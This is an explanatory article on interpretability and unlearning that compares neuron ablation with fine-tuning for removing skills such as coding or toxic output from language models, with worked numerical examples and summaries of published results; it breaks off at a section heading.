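# Neuron ablation and fine-tuning compared: changing what a language model does and finding where it does it

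## What do ablation and fine-tuning each change inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Ablation and fine-tuning are two common ways to change that behaviour afterwards. Ablation removes a component, such as a group of neurons, by replacing its contribution with zero or another value, and leaves the rest of the model alone. Fine-tuning resumes training on new examples, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model does better on those examples.

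*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives privacy, copyright and safety as the usual grounds for requests to remove something from a trained model. The model may have memorised private records or copyrighted text, or learned a dangerous skill. Retraining a large model from scratch for every request would cost far too much, so people edit the existing one. Locating a capability is a related but different goal. If a skill sat in a known handful of neurons, a developer could delete it and little else, or check for it without prompting the model to show it. Ablation serves both goals because it changes the model and provides evidence about where a capability is located.

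### The running sum

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector, which becomes a running sum of the layers' contributions. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

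Each layer adds to a token's vector twice. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens, then the feed-forward part adds a result computed from each token's vector separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) write the layer's output in *Backward Lens* as x + Attn(x) + FFN(x + Attn(x)), where x is the layer's input. The neurons discussed here are in the feed-forward part, which holds about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

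Writing x now for whatever vector enters the feed-forward layer, the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

FFN(x) = f(k₁ · x) v₁ + f(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ · x) vₙ

The vector kᵢ determines what neuron i responds to. The product kᵢ · x is large when x points in the same direction as kᵢ. The function f then decides how much of that response gets through; a simple choice, ReLU, passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The vector vᵢ is what the neuron writes into the residual stream. So a neuron always writes along the same direction, and only the amount varies with the input. (The formula omits constant bias terms. Many newer models also use a gated version in which each neuron has two reading vectors and multiplies their responses, but Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*,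 show that the output is still a sum over neurons.)

To test whether people could interpret the k's, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and showed annotators the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. The annotators found at least one repeated pattern for every neuron. Passages often shared a final word in the lower layers and tended to share a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers. For the v's, the researchers turned each vᵢ into a ranking of the vocabulary. In the upper layers, the top-ranked token matched the actual next token in the neuron's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

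That number is well above chance but still low, and the patterns on the reading side also deserve some suspicion. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which random directions in a model produced coherent-looking top examples about as often as trained neurons did. A more useful finding here is that most outputs come from neurons in combination. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single neuron in it.

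### Removing a term, or adjusting many

Ablating neuron i replaces f(kᵢ · x) with a constant. If the constant is zero, the term drops out of the sum. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe the general form of this operation in *Causal Abstraction* as a hard intervention, which replaces the rule that computes one variable with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. All the other neurons keep their k and v. Later layers also keep their weights, but they receive a different running sum, so their activity can change. The choice of which neurons to ablate is separate from the choice of replacement value, and both can change the result a good deal.

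Fine-tuning starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. (Averaging this over a text and undoing the logarithm gives perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often track perplexity on ordinary text to see whether an edit did wider damage.)

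Write δ for the direction in which a small change to the layer's output would raise the loss fastest. One gradient step then makes two changes to each neuron:

vᵢ ← vᵢ − η f(kᵢ · x) δ

kᵢ ← kᵢ − η f′(kᵢ · x) (δ · vᵢ) x

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and f′ is the slope of f, which for ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The first line moves what the neuron writes away from δ, in proportion to how active the neuron was. The second adds or subtracts a copy of the input, so that the neuron will respond more or less strongly to similar inputs. Katz and colleagues call these changes "imprint and shift". They show that in the last layer, −δ is mostly the vector for the target token, so the step adds a little of that vector to what every active neuron writes.

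### A layer with three neurons

This example uses a feed-forward layer with three neurons, vectors of two numbers, and ReLU as f. The values are invented, and the input is x = (1, 1).

| Neuron | k | v | Activity f(k · x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The output is (3, 1). Suppose the first number raises the score of some unwanted token. Ablating neuron 1 reduces the output to (1, 1) in a single operation.

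We can also use gradient descent to train the original layer toward the same output, (1, 1). For simplicity, the loss is half the squared distance to this target, so it starts at 2, and δ is the actual output minus the desired output, (2, 0). With η = 0.1, which is far larger than in real fine-tuning, one step changes v₁ from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0), k₁ from (2, 0) to (1.8, −0.2), v₂ from (1, 1) to (0.8, 1), and k₂ from (0, 1) to (−0.2, 0.8). Neuron 3 doesn't change because it was inactive.

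The new output is (1.44, 0.6), and the loss has fallen to about 0.18. The first number has moved most of the way to 1. The second was already at 1, but the step lowered it to 0.6 because neuron 2 contributes to both numbers and has become less active. A second step gives roughly (1.29, 0.72), which brings both numbers closer to 1.

The two edited layers look fairly similar on the input that motivated the edit. On other inputs they come apart:

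| Input | Original output | Neuron 1 ablated | After one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.44, 0.6) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.08, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (0.8, 4) |

For the input (1, 0), only neuron 1 was active, so ablating it removes the whole output, while the gradient step cuts the output roughly in half. For (−1, 1), neuron 1 is inactive, so ablating it changes nothing, but the gradient step still has an effect through neuron 2. Ablation removes a neuron's contribution completely but affects only inputs that would have activated that neuron, whereas a gradient step makes a partial change through every neuron that the training example activated.

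### How many weights does fine-tuning move?

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, changes roughly all of a model's weights a little. This is expected, because a real training set has thousands of examples, each with its own selection of active neurons. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. They found 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, and 68.5% to 96% unchanged after reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards or preferences instead of set answers. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different measure, with 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged after supervised fine-tuning and 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning.

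The changes in the second set of figures were not confined to a small part of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of them. Rounding also makes some weights look unchanged. Models usually run in a 16-bit number format, which loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but that most of the resulting changes vanish on conversion to 16 bits. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports changes in more than 99.4% of the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model, measured in the 32-bit copy that the training program keeps. These figures are for single updates, and small changes can add up over a run, so rounding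 may not explain all of what Mukherjee and colleagues saw. They attribute most of the effect to training on text close to what the model would already produce.

The examples, then, do most of the work of aiming a fine-tuning run. This is clearest in unlearning, where the purpose is to make a trained model lose a chosen skill or piece of knowledge and keep the rest. The researcher assembles a forget set, on which performance should fall, and a retain set, on which it should stay the same. The ideal result would be a model trained from scratch without the forget set. As *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) sets out, the usual approximation minimises a sum:

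(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

The forget loss is defined so that it falls as the model forgets, and λ sets how much weight preservation gets. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the forget set has to cover many phrasings of a few facts, while the retain set stands for every other fact the model knows, which nobody can list. Ablation itself involves no such weighted sum of losses. Its retain set, if there is one, is used to choose the neurons or measure the damage.

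### Neurons that serve several features

In the small example, deleting neuron 1 to fix the output for (1, 1) destroyed the output for (1, 0). Deleting a neuron in a real language model can likewise damage the model's output on unrelated subjects, because real neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and the things it responds to are called features, which are properties of the text such as "is in French".

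One popular explanation is superposition. A model may have use for far more features than it has dimensions. If most features are rare, it can give them overlapping directions with little interference, because two of them seldom occur together. Each neuron then takes part in several features, and each feature draws on several neurons. This is plausible, and small purpose-built networks do it, but it is less clear that it explains polysemantic neurons in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls that a hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues describe another possibility, that the features have separate directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Polysemantic neurons appear even in models with capacity to spare.

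Deleting a polysemantic neuron, one that contributes to several features, removes part of each of those features. When a feature depends on many neurons, deleting one of them leaves most of the feature intact. Fine-tuning works with the same shared neurons, but it can reduce one use of a neuron while a retain set, made up of examples of behavior the model should keep, helps preserve the others. Deletion can't be selective in this way because it removes the neuron's entire contribution.

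### Three senses of "located"

Researchers who say a behaviour is located in some part of a model may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

They may mean that *removing* the part impairs the behaviour. Ablation tests this directly, though a serious claim also needs evidence that the damage is reliable and confined to the target behaviour, and that removing random neurons doesn't have the same effect.

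They may mean that information can be *read* there. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's internal activity. In the three-neuron layer, neuron 3 is active exactly when the first input number is negative, so its activity reveals the sign. Yet for the input (1, 1), removing it changes nothing. In real models, Gurnee and colleagues (2023), as described by Shi and colleagues, found single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one of them raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, even though the neuron in the larger model was still a good indicator of a text's language.

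Or they may mean that a *weight change* there alters the behaviour. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because changing one neuron's weights can offset the effect of another. In the original three-neuron layer, changing only v₂, from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), makes the output for (1, 1) exactly (1, 1), the same as after ablating neuron 1. But neuron 1, which is responsible for most of the unwanted push, is still active, and neuron 2 now cancels that push.

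## How are the neurons to remove chosen, and what replaces their activity?

Anyone who ablates neurons has to decide which ones to remove and what number to put in place of their activity. Language models have too many neurons to test by removing each one in turn, since every neuron would need its own run over the test prompts. Most of the models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons, and these models have at most four billion weights, which is small by current standards. Researchers therefore rank neurons by a score that takes less compute (here called a selector) and remove the highest-ranked ones.

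### Comparing activity on two kinds of text

The simplest selectors compare a neuron's activity on text that shows the behaviour with its activity on text that doesn't. Write aᵢ(x) for the activity of neuron i on input x, which is the quantity f(kᵢ · x) in the feed-forward formula. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a ratio:

score(i) = (mean of |aᵢ| over the forget set) / (mean of |aᵢ| over the retain set + ε)

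The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The absolute value is there because many models replace ReLU with a smoother function that lets some slightly negative activity through. To remove coding ability, Pochinkov and Schoots used code from GitHub as the forget set and a general collection of text as the retain set. About a tenth of that collection was code, so they first filtered out everything labelled as GitHub.

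They also tried other measures of activity in both halves of the ratio: how often it is above zero, its root mean square, and its standard deviation. The standard deviation is a reasonable choice because a neuron with the same high activity on every input carries no information about the input. The choice of measure hardly mattered in OPT, a family of models from Meta, but it mattered a good deal in Galactica, another Meta family. The mean absolute activity did well most consistently.

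Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons in stages. At each step they deleted the top-ranked 2%, then recomputed the scores in the damaged model, because other parts of a model can take over from a missing one. This worked slightly better than a single large cut. The method also takes little compute. It needs only a small sample of each kind of text, and one forward pass (running the model on a text without training it) gives the activity of every neuron. A single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, was enough for models of up to 6.9 billion weights.

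A second selector subtracts instead of dividing:

score(i) = (mean of aᵢ over prompts with the behaviour) − (mean of aᵢ over contrasting prompts without it)

For toxicity, a researcher might pair insults with polite sentences on the same subject, so that neurons' responses to the subject cancel out. The computation again requires only forward passes, and most of the effort goes into writing pairs that differ in little except the behaviour. This is easy for grammar but much harder for something as broad as coding.

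Both selectors measure only how strongly a neuron responds. They leave out vᵢ, the vector that the neuron writes, so a neuron can score high without affecting the answer.

### Following the effect on the answer

Attribution selectors take the answer into account. In the best-known example, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in a blank in a sentence. The version they used has 12 layers, each with 3,072 feed-forward neurons.

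Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let āᵢ be the normal activity of neuron i on this prompt, and let P(a) be the probability that BERT gives to "Dublin" when the researcher fixes the neuron's activity at a. The score is

Attr(i) = āᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(α āᵢ) dα

Dai and colleagues computed it with a technique called integrated gradients. They raised the activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measured how steeply the probability was changing at each step, and averaged the slopes. The slope at the normal value alone can be misleading because it is nearly zero when BERT is already almost certain of "Dublin", even if removing the neuron would make that answer much less likely.

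By the fundamental theorem of calculus, Attr(i) equals P(āᵢ) − P(0), the drop in probability from zeroing neuron i by itself. The formula as written therefore uses 20 gradients to compute what one extra forward pass would give. It saves work only if the researcher scales a whole layer of neurons together and takes all their gradients at once. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts, which suggests that they did this, because separate calculations for all 36,864 neurons would need more than six million gradients. With this shortcut, the scores in a layer add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, but a single score need not match the effect of removing that neuron alone.

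Dai and colleagues then filtered the neurons twice. For each prompt, they kept neurons that had at least a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those that passed this test for at least about 70% of the phrasings of the same fact, adjusting this threshold until an average of two to five neurons remained per fact. The second filter was meant to exclude neurons that respond to the wording. It also requires more data, since each fact needs a known one-word answer and several phrasings. The full dataset had 27,738 facts and more than 250,000 prompts, and the average fact had 4.13 neurons after filtering.

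Zeroing the neurons that attribution selected for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31.17%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also selected neurons by how active they were. Zeroing those lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. This comparison is weak because those neurons are active on nearly everything, with an average activity of 2.47 on text that mentions both halves of a fact and 2.24 on random text. The attribution neurons averaged 0.485 and −0.018 on the same two kinds of text, so they respond to something more specific.

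In a separate editing test, Dai and colleagues took the vector that each selected neuron writes, subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer ranked first in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons instead. They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the vectors that 20 neurons write to zero. Erasing place of birth raised perplexity on prompts about that relation from 1,450 to 2,996, and on other relations from 120.3 to 121.6. Erasing work locations affected other relations more, raising their perplexity by 10.1%.

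The 29% figure is a relative change, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.36, which may still be the highest of any word. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, observed this when they applied the same selector to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Zeroing these neurons shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words but had little effect on which word BERT ranked highest.

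A small replication in *Darkness Visible* (2026) found the opposite effect. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter", which is odd if each neuron holds a particular fact. *Darkness Visible* suggests that these neurons push the model toward function words such as "the", so removing them makes the factual answer more likely. The replication used only 20 prompts, and its 20 neurons per prompt were a much looser selection than the handful that Dai and colleagues kept. But the result is consistent with the arithmetic above, because even scores that correctly predict the effect of removing each neuron alone don't determine the effect of removing 20 together.

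### Four neurons, three rankings

Suppose four neurons have the following average activity, and each unit of activity adds a fixed amount to the score of some unwanted token. The numbers are invented. A neuron's attribution to that token's score is then its activity on the forget set times its effect per unit. The ratio column ignores ε.

| Neuron | Activity, forget set | Activity, retain set | Effect per unit | Ratio | Difference | Attribution |
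|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

All three measures rank neuron C second, but it is probably the best one to remove, because it has a real effect on the unwanted token's score that is mostly confined to the forget set. The ratio puts A first, though removing A barely changes the score, and the difference puts B first, though removing B doesn't change it at all. Attribution puts D first. Removing D lowers the score by 6, but it does the same on the retain set, where the neuron may be useful.

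Small details of a formula can affect the ranking as much as the choice of formula does. Setting ε to 0.1 lowers A's ratio from 10 to 0.91 and moves A from first place to last.

Even closely related selection methods can also produce different results in practice. Li and Subramani compared two that both start from a pair of prompts, an original and a slightly altered version with a different answer. The first multiplies the change in a unit's activity by the gradient, averaged over points between the two prompts. The second replaces the gradient with a signal passed backwards through the layers under a rule that preserves its total. Both score all units together, without a separate forward pass for each. Across heads and feed-forward blocks, the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.36. For individual neurons, 16% of those selected by either method were selected by both.

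The selections for different prompts also overlapped little. In the same experiments, the neurons selected for at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. A filter like the one Dai and colleagues used can therefore discard most of the selected neurons. Consistent selection also doesn't guarantee a causal role. On a Boolean-logic task, removing the heads and blocks that recurred across prompts did hardly more damage than removing random ones.

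### Inferring importance from random knockouts

Another method needs neither gradients nor a separate test of every unit. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed random groups of units, measured the accuracy that remained, and worked out statistically which units were responsible for the losses. Their units are not neurons but attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models they studied, has 1,024 heads.

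Each trial zeroes a different random group. Write Φₘⱼ = 1 if trial m removes head j and 0 if it doesn't, and yₘ for the model's accuracy in that trial. With M trials, the researchers look for a baseline β and a list of effects xⱼ that minimise

(1/2M) Σₘ (yₘ − β − Σⱼ Φₘⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

The first part measures how poorly the effects explain the observed accuracies. The second penalizes every non-zero effect, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Without this penalty, 100 trials would not be enough to determine 1,024 unknowns. This kind of regression is called the Lasso, and recovering a few large values from a small number of mixed measurements is called compressed sensing. The heads to remove are those with the most negative xⱼ.

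The method assumes that only a few heads matter much for the task, and that the damage from removing several heads roughly equals the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. If both assumptions hold, the number of trials needed grows roughly with k log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N is the total.

For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues ran 100 trials on 100 word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each trial removed about 2% of the heads, so the average head was missing from only two trials. They balanced the groups so that every head was missing about equally often, which worked better than choosing groups at random. Removing the top five heads lowered accuracy on the full benchmark by 40.6 percentage points, averaged over three runs, and lowered the average on four general benchmarks by 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy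 by about 6 points. Removing the selected heads also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so the selection didn't depend only on some quirk of the word problems.

For code, scores on one benchmark fell by 6.9 to 49.0 points across the six models. Bair and colleagues excluded a few "universal" heads whose removal damaged nearly everything, which partly explains why the loss on general benchmarks was small. They call the selected heads necessary but not sufficient, because models that kept these heads and lost most of the others did badly.

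| Search method, GSM8K on Llama 3.1 8B | Model evaluations | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the worst head, search again, five times | 5,120 | −55.4 |
| Test each head once, take the top five | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Random knockouts, balanced | 100 | −48.4 |

The count of 100 evaluations appears to leave out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 trials at each of three group sizes, which comes to 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. The method saves many evaluations only if the user already knows roughly which settings work.

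The exact list of heads is also unstable. With 100 trials, a third of the top five matched the top five from one-by-one testing, and with 300 trials about half did. Bair and colleagues attribute this to two heads having most of the effect, so that noise more or less determines the other three. The choice of those two is convincing because, as they point out, Nikankin and colleagues had already found in 2024 that one mostly attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

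In principle the method could extend to neurons without many more trials, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. Its assumption that only a few units matter is a bigger problem. Geva and colleagues found that a feed-forward layer's output usually comes from many neurons in combination, and 100 trials may not be enough to separate their effects.

### What goes in the neuron's place

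Once the researcher has a list, each neuron on it still needs a replacement value. These are the main options:

| Method | What replaces aᵢ(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average of aᵢ over a dataset |
| Resample ablation | The value of aᵢ on another, randomly chosen input |
| Peak ablation | The most common value of aᵢ in a dataset |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage on the task |

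Setting a neuron's activity to zero is a reasonable choice for many feed-forward neurons, because their activity is close to zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots chose it for that reason. But suppose that a neuron's activity is between 4.8 and 5.2 on every text. Only the variation of 0.2 either way carries information about the text, and the later layers developed during training with about 5vᵢ always present in the running sum. Setting the activity to zero removes that information, but it also shifts the sum by about 5vᵢ, to a value it never had in training. The model may then perform much worse, which would make the neuron look important. Setting the activity to 5 instead would show that the model performs almost as well without the information.

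*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing a neuron's activity, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input, and only this effect measures what the neuron contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or process it in a way that never occurred in training.

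The mean can be an abnormal value as well. Take a neuron that is at 0 on 90% of inputs and at 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never has, while its most common value is 0. Resampling always gives a value that the neuron really takes, but often the wrong one for the input. If damage grew with the squared distance from the true value, the average damage for this neuron would be 9 with the mean, 10 with zero and 18 with resampling. (The last figure is always twice the first, because resampling adds the variation of the replacement to the variation that it removes.)

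Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation and compared it with the older methods. They divided each neuron's range of activity into narrow bins and replaced its activity with the middle value of the fullest bin. The neurons they studied are the individual numbers that an attention head produces before its final weight matrix. Most of these neurons have values centred on zero, but a minority don't. They removed neurons at random, in steps of 10%, and measured how often the model still predicted the right token. The table gives the percentages for Mistral 7B, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in blanks as BERT does.

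| Replacement | Mistral, 50% removed | Mistral, 90% removed | RoBERTa, 50% removed | RoBERTa, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 11.7 | 52.6 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 10.8 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 9.5 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
| Resample | 17.9 to 27.0 | 1.0 to 7.4 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 2.3 to 7.6 |

Peak ablation did best in Mistral, but by only a few points, and in RoBERTa it did worse than zero and mean ablation once 90% of the neurons had been removed. In an image model the differences between the three methods were negligible. Resampling was far worse in nearly every case, partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took the substitute values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Values from ordinary prompts might have done less harm.

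Li and Janson solve for the value directly. Their optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; aᵢ = a), M(x)) over the task

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; aᵢ = a) is its prediction with the neuron held at a, and L measures the gap between the two. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, its average loss is a mixture of their losses, and a mixture can't be lower than its lowest ingredient. If zeroing a unit does more damage than a*, the excess must be spoofing, since both remove everything the unit had to convey about the input.

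Li and Janson ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences in which two people go to a shop and the model has to name the one who receives something. For the median unit, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. So for a typical unit in this test, almost nine-tenths of the damage under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

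The ranking of the units also changed with the replacement value. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a more careful substitution, in which each unit receives its value from the same sentence with different names. The correlation with this reference ranking was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant. The reference method needs a matching sentence for every prompt, and for many tasks nobody can write one.

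Optimal ablation has its own drawbacks. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, separately for each unit and task, starting from the mean and keeping the rest of the model fixed. Because the constant is fitted to the task, it can also make the ablated model look better than it should. If nearly every prompt had the same answer, the constant could supply that answer by itself. Li and Janson mention a related risk, that the constant may activate a route through the model that the intact model doesn't use.

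The choice of value matters less when the effect is large and the question is coarse. When Bair and colleagues repeated their mathematics test with the mean instead of zero, the drop on GSM8K shrank from 40.6 to 36.3 points. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with either value. The choice is riskier when researchers rank single units by fairly small effects, as they usually do with neurons.

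If the goal is only to change the model, any of the constant replacements is easy to make permanent. Deleting neuron i and adding a*vᵢ to the layer's bias, the constant term in its output, has exactly the same effect as holding the neuron at a*. If a* is zero, nothing needs to be added. Resampling can't be made permanent this way because the replacement value changes from one run to the next.

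## Which works better for taking away a skill or a trait?

Neuron ablation needs less computation than fine-tuning, but the few direct comparisons don't show that it removes a skill or trait more cleanly. Where ablation did better, it was usually compared with weak fine-tuning. The most carefully tuned comparison favours fine-tuning, but it used a very small model and gives no figures for ablation.

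A fair comparison measures how much of a skill or trait each method removes for the same damage to the model's other behavior. Ablating more neurons or fine-tuning for more steps usually removes more of the target but also does more damage, so a method that removes 90% of a skill isn't necessarily better than one that removes 50%.

### Pruning away the ability to code

Pochinkov and Schoots measured this trade-off for coding. Their ratio-based method, selective pruning, deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons in each of 50 steps. After each step, they measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they pruned, accuracy on general text fell by about 20% when accuracy on code fell by 80%. With less pruning, accuracy fell by about 35% on code and 5% on general text.

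Perplexity rose 64-fold on code but also doubled on general text, which is a lot of damage to a model people still want to use.

It's also unclear whether pruning removed the model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text in the format of code. Accuracy on code counts brackets and indentation as well as logic, and Pochinkov and Schoots leave the question open.

The result depended on the model and the type of neuron pruned. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drop in performance on code and the drop on general text was 59.6 points with feed-forward neurons and 28.4 with attention neurons (the individual numbers inside an attention head). In Pythia-1.4B, a model of similar size from the research group EleutherAI, the gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 points with feed-forward neurons and 46.6 with attention neurons.

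Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout explains the difference. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, and OPT's training used it in the feed-forward layers while Pythia's didn't. They had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons and make it harder to remove, but the models trained with dropout were easier to prune selectively. OPT and Pythia differ in other ways too, so this explanation remains a guess.

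Similar skills were harder to separate. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't fine-tune any model to forget code, so these figures are for pruning alone.

### Toxicity and negated task vectors

They did compare pruning with fine-tuning on toxicity. The fine-tuning method was task-vector negation. Write θ₀ for the weights of the original model. A researcher first fine-tunes this model on toxic comments, which changes the weights to θ₁. The difference τ = θ₁ − θ₀ is called the task vector, and the edited model has the weights

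θ₀ − λτ

where λ sets the strength of the edit. The idea is that if moving along τ made the model more toxic, moving the opposite way should make it less toxic. With a single training step, this is the same as a gradient step that raises the loss on toxic text. Over a longer run the two methods differ, because each later step toward θ₁ starts from a model that is already better at toxic text.

Pochinkov and Schoots quoted the fine-tuning figures from earlier work and ran the pruning themselves. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million weights, and removed attention neurons in steps of 0.5% until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, the same increase as in the quoted result. By then they had removed 6.5% of the attention neurons. A classifier then scored 1,000 comments that the model wrote from a single prompt.

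| GPT-2 Large | Toxic comments | Mean toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, quoted run | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Task vector negated | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Original, new run | 3.5% | 0.08 | 18.0 |
| Attention neurons pruned | 0.3% | 0.02 | 18.5 |

The two baselines come from different runs. The original model should score the same in both, but it scored 4.8% in one and 3.5% in the other. That gap is larger than the gap between the two edited models, so pruning's slight advantage may not be real.

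The two methods roughly tied, and which one did better also depends on the measure. Pruning cut the number of toxic comments by 91% and fine-tuning by 83%, but pruning cut the mean score by about 75% and fine-tuning by about 83%. The final counts were only 3 and 8 comments out of 1,000, and a split at least that uneven would happen more than a fifth of the time if the two methods worked equally well.

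Pruning was less predictable in Llama 2 7B, a larger model from Meta. Removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons cut toxic comments from 1.5% to zero. Perplexity barely changed, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. But a second pruning step of the same size could reduce MMLU accuracy to zero and raise perplexity above 100,000.

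Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step removed a few "critical" feed-forward neurons with very high activity, because pruning attention neurons alone never caused a collapse. If those neurons are active on every text, holding them at their mean instead of zero might have prevented the collapse. They did try mean values in early tests on attention neurons, but these didn't work well.

The collapsed model produced no comments above the toxicity threshold because its output was garbled. Toxicity scores therefore mean little without a measure of fluency. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) makes the same point by noting that a classifier would rate a model that always writes "the" as non-toxic. It also reports that changing the activity of selected feed-forward neurons made OPT-125M less toxic but had no significant effect in four other small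 models.

A larger reduction can do much more harm to fluency. In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, edits to early feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL lowered toxic output from 62.86% to 28.61% on prompts that look innocent but tend to provoke it. Perplexity rose 36%, from 78.18 to 106.06. Choosing what to delete by location still gave a better balance of toxicity and perplexity than random edits in the early layers.

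### Cutting 12 connections

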